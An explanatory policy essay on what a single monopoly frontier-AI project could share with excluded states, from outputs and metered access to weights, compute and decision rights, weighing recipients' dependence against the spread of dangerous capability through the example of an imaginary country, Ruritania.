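# What a Monopoly AI Project Could Share with Other States: Outputs, Model Access, Weights, Compute or Decision Rights

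## What a single AI project could share, and who would be left outside

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them, and most other countries use models they had no part in making. Some researchers have proposed concentrating the work further, in a single project run by one government or a group of governments. It would be a monopoly project if nobody else developed frontier AI, either because the law forbade it or because nobody else could keep up. An excluded state is one with no control over such a project, even if the project sends it money or lets it use the models.

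The project could give excluded states very different things. Recipients may become more dependent than before if the project can take back what it shared, but sharing something that nobody can take back may give dangerous abilities to new actors. Which of these risks applies depends largely on how developers make a model and how people use it.

### Making and running a frontier model

Developers start by collecting vast amounts of text, images and other material. In pre-training, the most expensive stage, they feed this material to a neural network, a program made of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. When the network makes a mistake, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to bring the next attempt closer to the right answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks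 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the result in post-training, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer, and add software around it, such as filters that block harmful requests.

Training produces a final set of weights. The model is a function, y = f(x, w), where x is the user's question, w the weights and y the answer. Training is the search for a good w. Inference, or using the finished model, keeps w fixed and computes y for each new x. Anyone who has w, the accompanying code and enough chips can run inference as often as they like, even if they could never have afforded the training. Inference also takes computing power, and newer "reasoning" models need more of it for each question because they work through many intermediate steps before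 answering.

Companies and governments can exert control at each of these steps, starting with chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that single companies dominate some links in the chip supply chain: ASML in lithography machines and Nvidia in advanced chip design. Governments can also restrict training, since a large training run needs a great many chips and is hard to hide. After training, control depends almost entirely on who has the weights. A developer can keep them on its own machines and sell access through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which a customer's software sends questions and gets answers back. It can then set the price, refuse a request or close an account. A government can also order the developer to restrict access, as the US Commerce Department did in June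 2026 when, Fortune (2026) reported, it barred Anthropic from supplying its two newest models to foreign nationals. If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Even a developer that keeps its weights private passes on some of its model's abilities through the model's outputs. In distillation, someone trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier, but it can spread abilities from frontier models to others, even when no outsider has held the frontier models' weights.

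### The case for a single project

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term, often meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.) They argue that a system can improve rapidly during training, so inspectors who test only the finished model may come too late. They think overseers must therefore be able to monitor training and abort it, and that this requires one central facility and a ban on advanced development everywhere else. They also argue that safer designs are likely to sacrifice some speed and capability, so less safe designs will tend to win as long as developers compete.

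Member states would enforce the monopoly by controlling access to computing power. They would require cloud companies to refuse any training run above a set size, with a suggested limit of 10^24 calculations, and would withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal. Hausenloy and colleagues expect to lower the limit over time because better algorithms let developers get more out of the same chips. Outside countries could then lawfully use less computing power to train a model.

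Membership would be open to every nation, and members would share the benefits equitably. The first benefits would be scientific results, for example in medicine, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If the consortium later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains. The consortium would select its scientists based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security and, as far as possible, national balance. It would vet its findings before showing them even to researchers from member countries, because a technique for getting more ability out of a small, safe model might also work on the largest and least safe ones. A country that refused to sign would lose its supply of chips. Members with no scientist inside the consortium would see only what it chose to release. Members are supposed to influence the direction of AI development, but the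 proposal contains no voting rule and does not address political feasibility.

One of its three authors, Miotti, has since shifted emphasis and calls on governments to ban superintelligence in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Other papers still discuss a single project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats a global project as one possible condition for ending a treaty that limits AI development. The treaty's restrictions would continue to bind everyone outside the project, which could become powerful relative to any one signatory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a smaller project, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. The allies would bring money, talent and other resources, but the paper counts joint decisions and the sharing of access and benefits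 among the disadvantages, so the leading state would be accepting these in order to gain partners.

Even supporters of a monopoly dispute whether it would make the world safer. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) compares an international project with regulated private companies and finds that a monopoly could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, but could also concentrate power, invite its abuse and slow innovation. Compared with a project run by the United States alone, an international one would make it harder for any single country to use AI to set up a dictatorship, but would be more bureaucratic and harder to secure. Forethought tentatively favours an international project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat. Under its plan, non-members that stopped training frontier models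 would get cheap restricted access, trade in AI products and a share of the equity, while other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

### From finished goods to votes

Ruritania, an imaginary country, serves here as an example of an excluded state. It has thirty million people, good universities, a public health service and a few ordinary data centres, but no chip factory and no company near the frontier of AI development. Its doctors are losing patients to an infection that existing antibiotics no longer cure.

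Suppose the project shares only its *outputs*, meaning what its AI produces and not the AI itself. Ruritania might receive a shipment of a new antibiotic, the formula for it, or a sum of money. The doses run out, and the treasury can spend the money on whatever it chooses, but only once. Ruritania can keep the formula permanently, but needs a suitable factory to use it. In each case the project, rather than Ruritania, decided to work on antibiotics.

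With *metered access*, Ruritania can choose which problems to work on. Its researchers use an account and access keys to send questions to the project's machines and receive answers, within the project's limits and at its price. They may build a good deal of software that relies on this access, and all of it will stop working if the project closes the account.

If the project hands over *weights*, Ruritania can run the model on its own chips, adapt it to its own language and ask it anything without a foreign company reading the questions. But the weights do not improve as newer models are developed, and anyone who steals a copy has the same model. The project could give the weights to one government under conditions instead of publishing them. It might also remove or block certain abilities first, in virology for example, to produce a *capability-limited model*, which it could share as weights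 or through metered access.

A *compute allotment* is a grant of chips or of time on chips. Ruritania would keep granted chips on its own territory, while granted time would be on machines in another country, and the provider could increase, reduce or withdraw it. Ruritania could use either to run, adapt or train models, so compute is the most flexible technical resource a project could share, but the provider would find its eventual use hard to predict.

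*Know-how* consists of training code, documentation and people who have learned the work, and those people can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that in 2022 only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India stayed there.

*Decision rights* give Ruritania some say over what the project does and who gets the results, through a vote, a veto or physical control over something the project needs, such as a data centre on Ruritanian soil. They do not in themselves give Ruritania any medicine or the model.

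The list runs from finished goods to power over the project, but it doesn't rank the forms of sharing by value. One per cent of the voting power may be worth less to Ruritania than a dependable supply of antibiotics. A project could share in more than one form, and several forms are worth little alone, since weights need chips to run on and chips need engineers.

### Three categories and three motives

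The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, published the report by Dennis and colleagues to clarify a discussion in which "benefit sharing" had come to mean many things. They sort the options into three categories that follow the order of production: the resources that go into AI, the systems that come out, and the profits from those systems. They had in mind several competing developers, mostly American and Chinese, and low- and middle-income recipients. Their categories only partly match what Ruritania might receive.

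| Form of sharing | Category in Dennis and colleagues | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: money | Financial proceeds | Cash transfers, a global fund, dividends from AI companies |
| Outputs: goods and findings | No category of its own | Targeted applications for health or farming appear under access |
| Metered access | Access to systems | Subsidised APIs, lower prices in poorer countries |
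| Weights | Access to systems | Open-source and open-weight models |
| Compute allotment | Development resources | Shared pools of chips, cloud credits |
| Know-how | Development resources | Training programmes, published training methods |
| Decision rights | None | "Sharing governance", as an additional form |

Which category weights are placed in matters most. For someone who wants to know how many people can use a model, an API and a download belong together, because both let people who did not build the model use it. But the provider can switch off an API, whereas a downloaded file keeps working. Dennis and colleagues are aware of this, and in their chapter on risks they recommend controlled access partly because nobody can recall a capability once it has spread widely. Still, a government that reads only the category "access" could mistake a service the provider can withdraw for a model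 it would get to keep.

Their report discusses decision rights near the end, among the next steps, as a voice in international agreements rather than votes inside a project. It cites a United Nations count of membership in seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the members of the G7, a group of rich democracies, belonged to all seven, and 118 countries belonged to none. The report lists company shares, which can carry votes, among the financial proceeds, as a source of dividends.

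A monopoly would also remove one reason Dennis and colleagues give for caution about deliberate sharing, which is that it may prove redundant because prices are falling and downloadable models already reach most of the world. They add that both trends may depend on the market staying competitive. A single developer would have no rival to undercut its prices or publish a comparable model, so Ruritania would get only the frontier AI that the project allowed it to have.

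The report traces calls for sharing to three motives, each of which favours different forms of sharing. The first is economic growth, especially in poorer countries, which favours forms that are affordable and quick to use. Access alone often does not meet both conditions. In January 2025, a ChatGPT subscription at 20 dollars a month cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries, and about a third of the world's population had no reliable internet connection. Sharing money has the advantage that a government can spend it on whatever its country lacks, such as power lines or clinics.

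The second motive is self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue control from outside. This motive favours sharing chips, data and training for local engineers. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary also titled *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that sharing these is the most likely to spread dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses, and that money, though flexible, may do nothing for a country that wants to take part in developing AI. Access to a foreign model can even weaken self-determination, because a country that has built its public services on the model can be threatened with losing it. If the provider breaks its promise, the country may be more vulnerable than if it had never been promised anything.

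The third motive is geopolitical. Leading states may share to win allies and markets, to reward countries that accept common safety rules, or to make losing the AI race less frightening and so persuade others not to run it. The first two aims favour sharing that the giver can withdraw, because an ally that already has everything has less reason to stay loyal. Metered access appeals to the provider because it gives this leverage, which recipients fear for the same reason. It is harder to say which form of sharing would calm a race. Sharing technology may narrow the gap between leader and follower, and a follower that sees a chance of winning may then join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Sharing money and finished goods raises that problem much less.

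Any decision to share must account for proliferation, the spread of dangerous capability to actors who did not have it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would buy or build advanced AI and distribute access to it. They doubted that it could spread powerful technology widely, as its purpose required, without also spreading the dangerous parts. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) makes non-proliferation one of the three pillars of benefit-sharing, alongside the redistribution of economic gains and the transfer of technology and skills. Under this definition, a transfer counts as benefit-sharing only if it is done safely.

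Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the word "sharing" may itself mirror dependency, because one side owns and the other receives. They say that governments outside the rich world stress sovereignty and control over AI. Their list of what a fair arrangement might distribute includes decision-making power and independence. They suggest India, OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, as a state with enough bargaining power to make demands. Ruritania has no market of that size. A monopoly project would weaken even India's position, because India could still refuse the product but could no longer buy from a rival.

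## How to tell whether a transfer creates dependence or spreads danger

Before accepting something from the project, Ruritania should consider what would happen if the project later took it back. Whether other countries should be comfortable with the transfer depends on who else might end up with the same capability. Social scientists have long studied reliance on a supplier, mostly in ordinary trade, and their definitions need little change to apply to AI. The spread of dangerous capability needs a separate test, because a transfer that creates little dependence can still spread danger, and vice versa.

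### What it means to depend on a supplier

"Dependence" ordinarily means either that one thing affects another, as when the price of bread depends on the harvest, or that someone relies on something to meet a need and would be worse off without it. Baldwin (1980), in *Interdependence and power*, looked up the word's history in the *Oxford English Dictionary* and found that the examples about world affairs used the second meaning. One seventeenth-century example is about relying on foreign countries for hemp. Baldwin treats dependence in this sense as an opportunity cost, meaning whatever a party would give up by ending the relationship.

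Political scientists call the looser meaning sensitivity and the stricter one vulnerability. Dependence on an AI project means vulnerability. The distinction is usually credited to Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977), although Baldwin found it in a 1970 essay by Kenneth Waltz. If the project raised its prices and Ruritania's hospital bills rose the same month, Ruritania would be sensitive to the project's decisions. It would be vulnerable only if the hospitals had no good substitute, so that the damage continued after the government had done what it could.

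The economist Albert Hirschman connected this idea to political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). In a passage that Baldwin quotes, Hirschman argued that the influence one country acquires over another through trade depends on how much the other gains from it, because that gain is how much poorer the other would be if the trade stopped. A fair and profitable bargain therefore creates dependence too. One of his cases was Germany's trade with its poorer eastern neighbours in the 1930s. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (1988) quotes his view that German policy began for economic reasons, before Hitler took power, and that even "harmless" trade between large and small countries contains an element of power.

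Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, reached a similar definition from the sociology of small groups. A's dependence on B rises with how much A cares about goals that B can help or hinder, and falls with how easily A can reach those goals elsewhere, counting what A would give up to use the alternatives. He then equated B's power over A with A's dependence on B. On this view, power belongs to a relationship rather than to a person or a state, so it makes little sense to call the project powerful without saying over whom. Power is also a potential, so the project would have power over Ruritania even if it never made a demand.

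### Who decides what the agreement leaves out

Ruritania can remove only part of the risk with a well-drafted agreement. Grossman and Hart (1986) explain why in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*. They separate specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover everything the contract does not mention and belong to the asset's owner. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a set number of copies of a book and later learns that a second print run would be profitable. The contract doesn't mention a second run, so whoever owns the printing press decides whether to allow it. The two will probably strike a deal, but a printer who owns the press can get a larger share of the profit because it can refuse.

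An agreement with the project might promise Ruritania a million questions a month to a named model, but not cover what happens if an epidemic triples demand or the project replaces that model with a better one. The project would decide in those cases because it owns the machines. The two sides can't both have residual rights over the same decision, meaning the right to decide what the agreement leaves open, because any such right one party gains is lost by the other.

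In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) define ownership by a single right, the right to exclude others from using an asset, and distinguish it from a claim on the asset's profits. A state could therefore collect dividends from an AI project for years without having any power to stop the project from cutting off its access.

In their main example, a chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that would be worth 240 to a rich customer, but only aboard one particular yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer. The chef can then expect only a third of the 240, or 80, and so will not spend the 100. If the chef or the customer owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef can expect half, or 120, and learns the cuisine. Ruritania resembles the chef because it must retrain its doctors and rewrite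 its hospital software before it knows what terms the project will set in later years. If it fears those terms, it may adopt too little AI and lose the benefit, even if the project never cuts anyone off.

Hart and Moore also show that when two assets are useless apart, such as the yacht's galley and its hull, one party should own both. If each has a different owner, anyone who wants to use the yacht has to satisfy both owners. A state that holds a model's weights but rents chips abroad has the same problem, because its chip supplier can still stop the model from running.

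### The cost of a cutoff

These ideas fit into a short formula. Let *v* be the monthly value that a recipient gets with the supply, *f* the monthly value it would get from its fallback, *m* the number of months it needs to replace the supply, and *s* the one-off cost of switching. Then

cost of a cutoff = (*v* − *f*) × *m* + *s*

The figures in the table are invented and could be millions in any currency.

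| Ruritania's situation | *v* | *f* | *m* | *s* | Cost of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It uses the project's models in some public services | 10 | 7 | 12 | 5 | (10 − 7) × 12 + 5 = 41 |
| Same use, with a better fallback | 10 | 9 | 12 | 5 | (10 − 9) × 12 + 5 = 17 |
| Much deeper use across the economy | 20 | 12 | 12 | 5 | (20 − 12) × 12 + 5 = 101 |

With a better fallback, Ruritania would lose 17 in a cutoff instead of 41, although the project can close Ruritania's account as easily as before and Ruritania still gets 10 a month from it. With deeper use, it would lose 101, but it would still get 12 a month after the cutoff, more than the 10 it first got with everything working. Ruritania has become both richer and more dependent, as Hirschman's reasoning would suggest. A government that tried only to minimise its dependence would refuse useful technology, so it needs to weigh the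 loss from a cutoff, and the chance of one, against the gain while supply lasts.

The fallback can also get worse after Ruritania accepts the offer. Its hospitals might stop maintaining their older software, for example, so that *f* falls from 7 to 5. Ruritania would then lose (10 − 5) × 12 + 5 = 65 from a cutoff. Over the year it took to recover, it would end up (7 − 5) × 12 + 5 = 29 worse off than if it had never accepted. Since it gains 3 a month from the project, it would need nearly ten months of supply before the cutoff to break even.

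A provider can deliberately weaken a recipient's fallback. Dennis and colleagues mention terms that forbid a recipient from developing competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud computing. Such terms lower *f* and lengthen *m*. Dennis and colleagues also describe how leading states could put new controls on technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease those controls in return for concessions.

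A recipient can also try to reduce its dependence. According to a commentary on interest.co.nz, Hirschman described a second use of trade besides influence, the "supply effect", in which a country stockpiles resources and buys from reliable partners. The commentary cites today's stockpiles of rare earths and efforts at self-sufficiency in semiconductors as examples of the same strategy. Ruritania could stockpile antibiotics but not answers to questions its doctors have yet to ask, although it could keep a copy of an older open-weight model for emergencies.

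The formula assumes the same loss every month, but a hospital might suffer most in the first week and improvise afterwards. Replacing the supply has to mean regaining what Ruritania had on the day of the cutoff, because the frontier will have advanced by then. Under a monopoly, *m* is the hardest number to estimate. No rival sells an equivalent, so Ruritania must wait for an open-weight model to catch up or build a replacement itself. If the law forbids both, *m* has no upper limit.

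Dependence, meaning what a country would lose in a cutoff, is easy to confuse with poverty or trade. A very poor country that uses no AI would lose nothing, so it does not depend on the project. Baldwin notes that in 1972 the economist Richard Cooper took "economic interdependence" to refer normally to the dollar value of transactions, but that value can overstate or understate dependence. A country that spends heavily on wheat may lose little when one of its ten suppliers drops out, while its whole tax office may rely on a cheap AI subscription.

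### What the provider would lose

The provider also loses something when it cuts off a customer, and the same formula applies. If the project earns 1 a month from Ruritania and needs four months to find another customer for the same computing time, it loses (1 − 0) × 4 = 4. It can then threaten Ruritania with a loss of 41, and would lose 4 itself by carrying out the threat. But if some of the project's most important machines were in Ruritania, Ruritania could respond by closing the building that houses them, and the project might lose (30 − 24) × 10 + 20 = 80.

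Emerson calls the difference between two parties' power over each other a power advantage. Comparing 41 with 80 suggests that Ruritania now has the advantage, but the losses need to be compared with each side's means, because a sum that would ruin a small country may matter little to a large project. He also warns that equal power does not cancel out. Two parties that could each ruin the other have a great deal of control over one another, even if neither dominates.

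He lists four changes that make an unequal relationship more equal. First, the weaker party can come to care less about what the stronger one supplies. Ruritania, for example, might keep AI out of services that cannot stop for a day. Second, the weaker party can find other sources, which raises *f*. Third, the stronger party may come to want more from the weaker one. Fourth, the stronger party may lose its own alternatives, typically because weaker parties form a coalition. If the project needed sites with cheap electricity, Ruritania and its neighbours could agree to offer theirs only together.

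Emerson distinguishes all of these from what he calls cost reduction, in which the weaker party changes its values so that compliance hurts less. For example, Ruritanian officials might come to see the project's acceptable-use rules as good sense. They would mind the rules less, but Ruritania would be just as vulnerable to the project's next demand.

Even a very unequal relationship may give the stronger side little political influence. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* uses bargaining theory to argue this against Hirschman and against Keohane and Nye. Suppose the project wants Ruritania's vote at the United Nations, which is worth 6 to the project and which Ruritania would pay 8 to keep. If the project is strong enough to extract something worth 8 to Ruritania, it would do better to raise its prices by 8 and take the money. It has reason to ask for the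 vote only if the vote is worth more to the project than to Ruritania, regardless of which is more dependent on the other. In 1978, Hirschman himself doubted that trade gave states as much influence as his book had implied.

The argument is a useful corrective, but it assumes that both bargainers have complete information and that the supplier can set its own price. A project that had promised to serve Ruritania cheaply could not collect its 8 in money, so it would have more reason to ask for the vote. The argument's author also concedes that a foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than the market suggests when customers face an interruption, as happened with oil.

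The more a cutoff would harm a state, the more exposed that state is, but coercion requires someone to exploit the exposure. A provider coerces Ruritania when it threatens a cutoff to make Ruritania do something it would otherwise refuse. A fire, a bankruptcy or a safety scare could also stop supply without anyone making a demand, and Ruritania's hospitals would lose just as much.

### Three questions about dangerous capability

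If a transfer leaves Ruritania with little to lose from a cutoff, that is good for Ruritania, but the same transfer may alarm other countries. Ruritania has reasons to worry too. Dennis and colleagues note that harm from misused AI, such as an engineered pathogen, would cross borders and might be worst in countries with the fewest resources to respond. A transfer that turned the recipient into a rival developer would also bring back the racing that a monopoly is meant to reduce.

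*Who ends up with the capability?* It may reach people the agreement doesn't name, such as contractors, thieves and whoever governs Ruritania in ten years. The answer also depends on which capability is transferred. A shipment of antibiotics doesn't help Ruritania design molecules, and the formula for an antibiotic lets it make only that drug. A model that designs antibiotics could also help someone design a poison. With metered access, Ruritania's researchers can use the model only for requests the project allows. Someone who steals their access keys faces the same filter, but someone who steals the weights can spend as long as they like trying to remove any safeguards.

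*Can the project undo the grant?* Some grants are easier to undo than others. Closing an account stops the user from asking more questions, but the user keeps the earlier answers, and one of those may be enough to cause harm. A provider can stop delivering chips more easily than it can retrieve the ones it has delivered. Being able to undo a grant matters most when nobody knows what a model can do, because developers may discover a dangerous ability months after release. If they have not shared the weights, they can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

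*How much does the grant add to what is already available?* The added danger is the difference between what a malicious person could do before and after the transfer. If anyone can already download a similar model, giving Ruritania the weights adds little danger, even though the project could never take them back. Under a monopoly, however, the best public model might stay the same while the project's models improved, so each later transfer would add more than the one before.

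Both tests therefore depend on what people can get elsewhere. A good open-weight model gives Ruritania a fallback and reduces the extra danger from anything the project hands over. A monopoly that prevents such models from appearing makes its customers more dependent and its own transfers more dangerous. But if Ruritania trained a capable model of its own and kept it secret, it would have a better fallback, while a leak of the project's weights would be as dangerous as before, because outsiders would have gained nothing from Ruritania's model.

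### Does independence end safety control?

Many of the disagreements about sharing turn on a claim that the recipient's independence and the provider's control over safety are incompatible. The argument for it has four premises:

1. A state stops depending on the project only when it can keep using what it received against the project's wishes.
2. The project can prevent dangerous uses of what it has shared only as long as it can stop the recipient from using it.
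3. The project cannot have the power to stop dangerous uses without also having the power to stop ordinary ones.
4. What the project shares can do serious harm that was not already possible.

If all four premises are true, any transfer that makes Ruritania independent also leaves the project unable to prevent serious harm. The project would then have to either keep Ruritania dependent or accept that loss of control. Each premise is plausible, but any of them could be false.

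Ruritania may not need permanent possession to be independent. In the table, a better fallback reduced the loss from a cutoff to 17, even though the project kept full power to close the account. Ruritania could also be protected if it had something the project needed, because a cutoff would then do the project too much harm. A defender of the premise would reply that excluded states lack a good fallback under a monopoly, and that most of them have nothing the project could not find elsewhere.

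Safety control probably doesn't always require a way to stop the recipient, either. The project could remove a dangerous ability before handing anything over, or governments could control the laboratory equipment that a would-be poisoner needs. Monitoring could also help, for instance through chips that report how people use them. But Dennis and colleagues warn that monitoring may limit what recipients can do with shared resources, and so undermine the self-determination that the sharing was meant to promote.

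Grossman and Hart offer the strongest support for treating the two powers as inseparable. They argue that an owner cannot commit to intervening only in certain cases, because residual rights cover the situations that nobody could describe in advance. A project that kept a switch for emergencies would also decide what counted as an emergency, and it might act in good faith and still entrench its position. Dennis and colleagues give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. States without nuclear weapons accepted its restrictions to make the world safer, and the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time. But an agreement could require several states to approve a cutoff, or let the project block a single dangerous use while the rest of the service continued. Whether such an arrangement would survive a crisis depends on who physically controls the machines.

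Much of what the project could share may not be dangerous. Money and antibiotics raise few of these worries, and a model that only reads X-rays would be of little use to a terrorist. General-purpose models are harder to share safely because the skills that help a vaccine researcher overlap with those that help someone make a weapon. Dennis and colleagues think it might be possible to share AI systems without the abilities most relevant to national security, but they expect this to be hard in practice and possibly of limited benefit to recipients.

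## Sharing finished goods, services and money

Output sharing looks like the least risky offer a monopoly project could make, because the AI itself never leaves the project. How dependent Ruritania becomes on the project varies a lot, mostly with whether the project has to keep supplying something after the handover.

### One-off outputs, recurring services and money

The project cannot take back a one-off output once it has shared it. If it publishes a proof of a theorem, mathematicians everywhere can check it and build on it, whatever the project does next. A drug formula is just as permanent, unless the project patents it and licenses it on terms it can later change. Volvo gave up that power over the three-point seat belt, which its engineer Nils Bohlin invented in 1959. The company filed an open patent, so rival carmakers could copy the belt without paying.

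In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) contrast the seat belt with obstetric forceps. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, hiding them under surgical drapes during births. Their patients benefited, but no other doctor could learn the method. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn, who had independently invented a similar device, showed it in public and published the details. Forceps entered standard practice within a decade.

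The Chamberlens provided a recurring service. An AI project might do the same by sending Ruritania a daily flood forecast or redesigning a vaccine each year as a virus changes. Ruritania would never query the model directly, as it could with metered access. It would still be vulnerable if deliveries stopped, because forecasts quickly go out of date.

Money can be either kind of output. The project cannot easily recover a grant that Ruritania has spent, but it can stop a yearly payment. The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to make up a noticeable share of world economic output. The promise costs a company little when it signs, because such profits look unlikely then.

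Suppose, with invented figures, that world output is 100 trillion dollars a year and that the project owes 20% of any profit above 1% of that. On a profit of 3 trillion it would owe 20% of 2 trillion, or 400 billion. Split equally among eight billion people, this comes to 50 dollars each, or 1.5 billion dollars for Ruritania's thirty million. On a profit of 900 billion the project would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for companies, and a government project might never report a windfall at all, for example if it used its computing power for defence or sold its services at cost. Dividends have the same weakness. (Shares can also carry votes, but those are a form of decision rights.)

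### The case that outputs are enough

Outputs can reach people quickly because recipients need neither chips nor AI engineers, and most outputs pose little danger. Dennis and colleagues similarly regard basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development goals as promising, low-risk steps that donors could take immediately, though they are unsure how to design more ambitious schemes.

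Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue on moral grounds that everyone in the world has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who contributed nothing to it. They separate this claim from a right to a say in how the technology is governed, which they think people probably also have. A project could therefore meet the material claim in full without releasing any weights or granting any votes. One of their five arguments, from human rights, supports medicine for Ruritania more strongly than a share of the project's fortune, because it weakens once people's basic needs are met.

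They also give a reason to prefer technology to cash, which is that development aid often comes with conditions and distortions, whereas mobile phones have improved livelihoods, education and public health in poor countries without these problems. This counts against relying on a fund like the Windfall Clause, but it is a weaker argument for sharing finished outputs, because most of them have fewer uses than a phone.

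### Who would keep the surplus from AI

Excluded states might also prosper because AI is worth little on its own. A 2026 newsletter essay from Forethought makes this argument for "middle powers" such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. To produce anything of value, a firm has to combine AI with other inputs, such as factories, physical labour, expert know-how, relationships with suppliers and trusted brands. If the owners of these inputs keep most of the surplus, and most of the inputs are outside the United States, much of the gain from AI will go to people in other countries.

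Forethought gives two reasons to doubt that AI's owners will keep most of the value it creates. Makers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small fraction of the value, and several AI companies may sell similar products and undercut each other. The second reason doesn't apply to a monopoly. Suppose a Ruritanian furniture factory earns 100 a month without AI and 140 with it, and that the model costs 5 a month to run. Competing suppliers would push the price down towards 5, leaving the factory about 35 of the extra 40. A single supplier could charge 39 and leave it 1. The supplier might charge less, because it doesn't know exactly what each customer gains or because its government wants grateful allies, but the factory would be relying on that ignorance or goodwill. A monopoly also weakens the historical reason, since many firms eventually learned to make steam engines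 and electric motors and so had to compete with each other.

Lower prices would make the factory more dependent, as Hirschman would have expected. A cutoff would cost it 35 a month at a price of 5, but only 1 at a price of 39.

The premise about location is true of the rest of the world as a whole, since most factories and workers are outside the United States. But the rest of the world includes China and Germany as well as Ruritania, and a country with few factories and no famous brands may receive very little. Who owns an input also matters more than where it is located. If an American company owns the furniture factory, much of the surplus will leave Ruritania as profit.

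Both premises become harder to defend if AI can replace the inputs, because an input earns a share of the surplus only while it is scarce. Once a model can do the work of Ruritania's engineers, customers have less reason to pay for their know-how, and capable robots would similarly reduce the demand for manual labour. Dennis and colleagues, writing in early 2025, found that AI was raising productivity mainly in software-heavy work and helping less with manual work, but they could not rule out that it would later substitute for labour very cheaply. Land, minerals and electricity would probably keep their value longest. Forethought advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, which complement powerful AI, and presents the argument about surplus only as a hope. By default, it expects the United States to dominate the world economy, and it uses 99% of world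 output as an illustration. The argument is most convincing while AI is already valuable but still needs other countries' workers and machines.

Even then, the argument assumes that firms in those countries can keep using frontier models, and Forethought treats access as the most important thing for middle powers to secure. The argument therefore gives little support to sharing only outputs. Recipients keep more of the surplus when they must finish the outputs themselves. For example, Ruritania's factory contributes and earns nothing if the project ships finished furniture, but it still has work to do if the project ships a better design.

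### How outputs can deepen dependence

The project decides what to make, so it may never give priority to an infection that kills people in Ruritania and almost nowhere else. Ruritania's researchers also learn little from the finished product. They could study a new molecule and perhaps improve it, but they would not learn how to search for the next one.

Free goods can also drive out local producers. Suppose a small Ruritanian company makes older antibiotics, and take the figures from the first row of the earlier table: the project's drug is worth 10 a month, the company's products would provide 7 if supply stopped, and the loss from a cutoff would be 41. If free doses had already put the company out of business, the fallback would be worth only 4 and replacing the supply would take twenty-four months, so the loss would rise to (10 − 4) × 24 + 5 = 149. The project could avoid this by sending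 the formula and paying the company to manufacture the drug.

Some outputs reduce dependence permanently because they remove the need for further help. If a vaccine wiped out an infection, Ruritania would no longer need to import anything to fight it. Most needs, however, recur, including software security.

### Software fixes as a shared output

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release. But when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people who will never be allowed to use the model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos. A hospital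 clerk in Ruritania would get all 271 fixes by updating the browser, and Anthropic could not take them back.

The project produced discoveries much faster than fixes. In its May update, Anthropic counted more than ten thousand serious flaws that it and its partners had found. It had reported 530 serious flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and they had fixed 75. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of such low numbers and objected that the company was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. Anthropic's explanation was that many reports were recent, that it was probably missing some fixes, and that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

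Later figures support the point about overload. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 5,087 flaws of all severities reported to open-source projects by 2 November, of which maintainers had fixed 629, or about 12%. These figures cover Anthropic's own scanning and exclude flaws that partners fixed in their own products. A flaw counts as fixed once the maintainer releases a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that notable organisations across the industry published about 1,550 records of serious flaws in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos.

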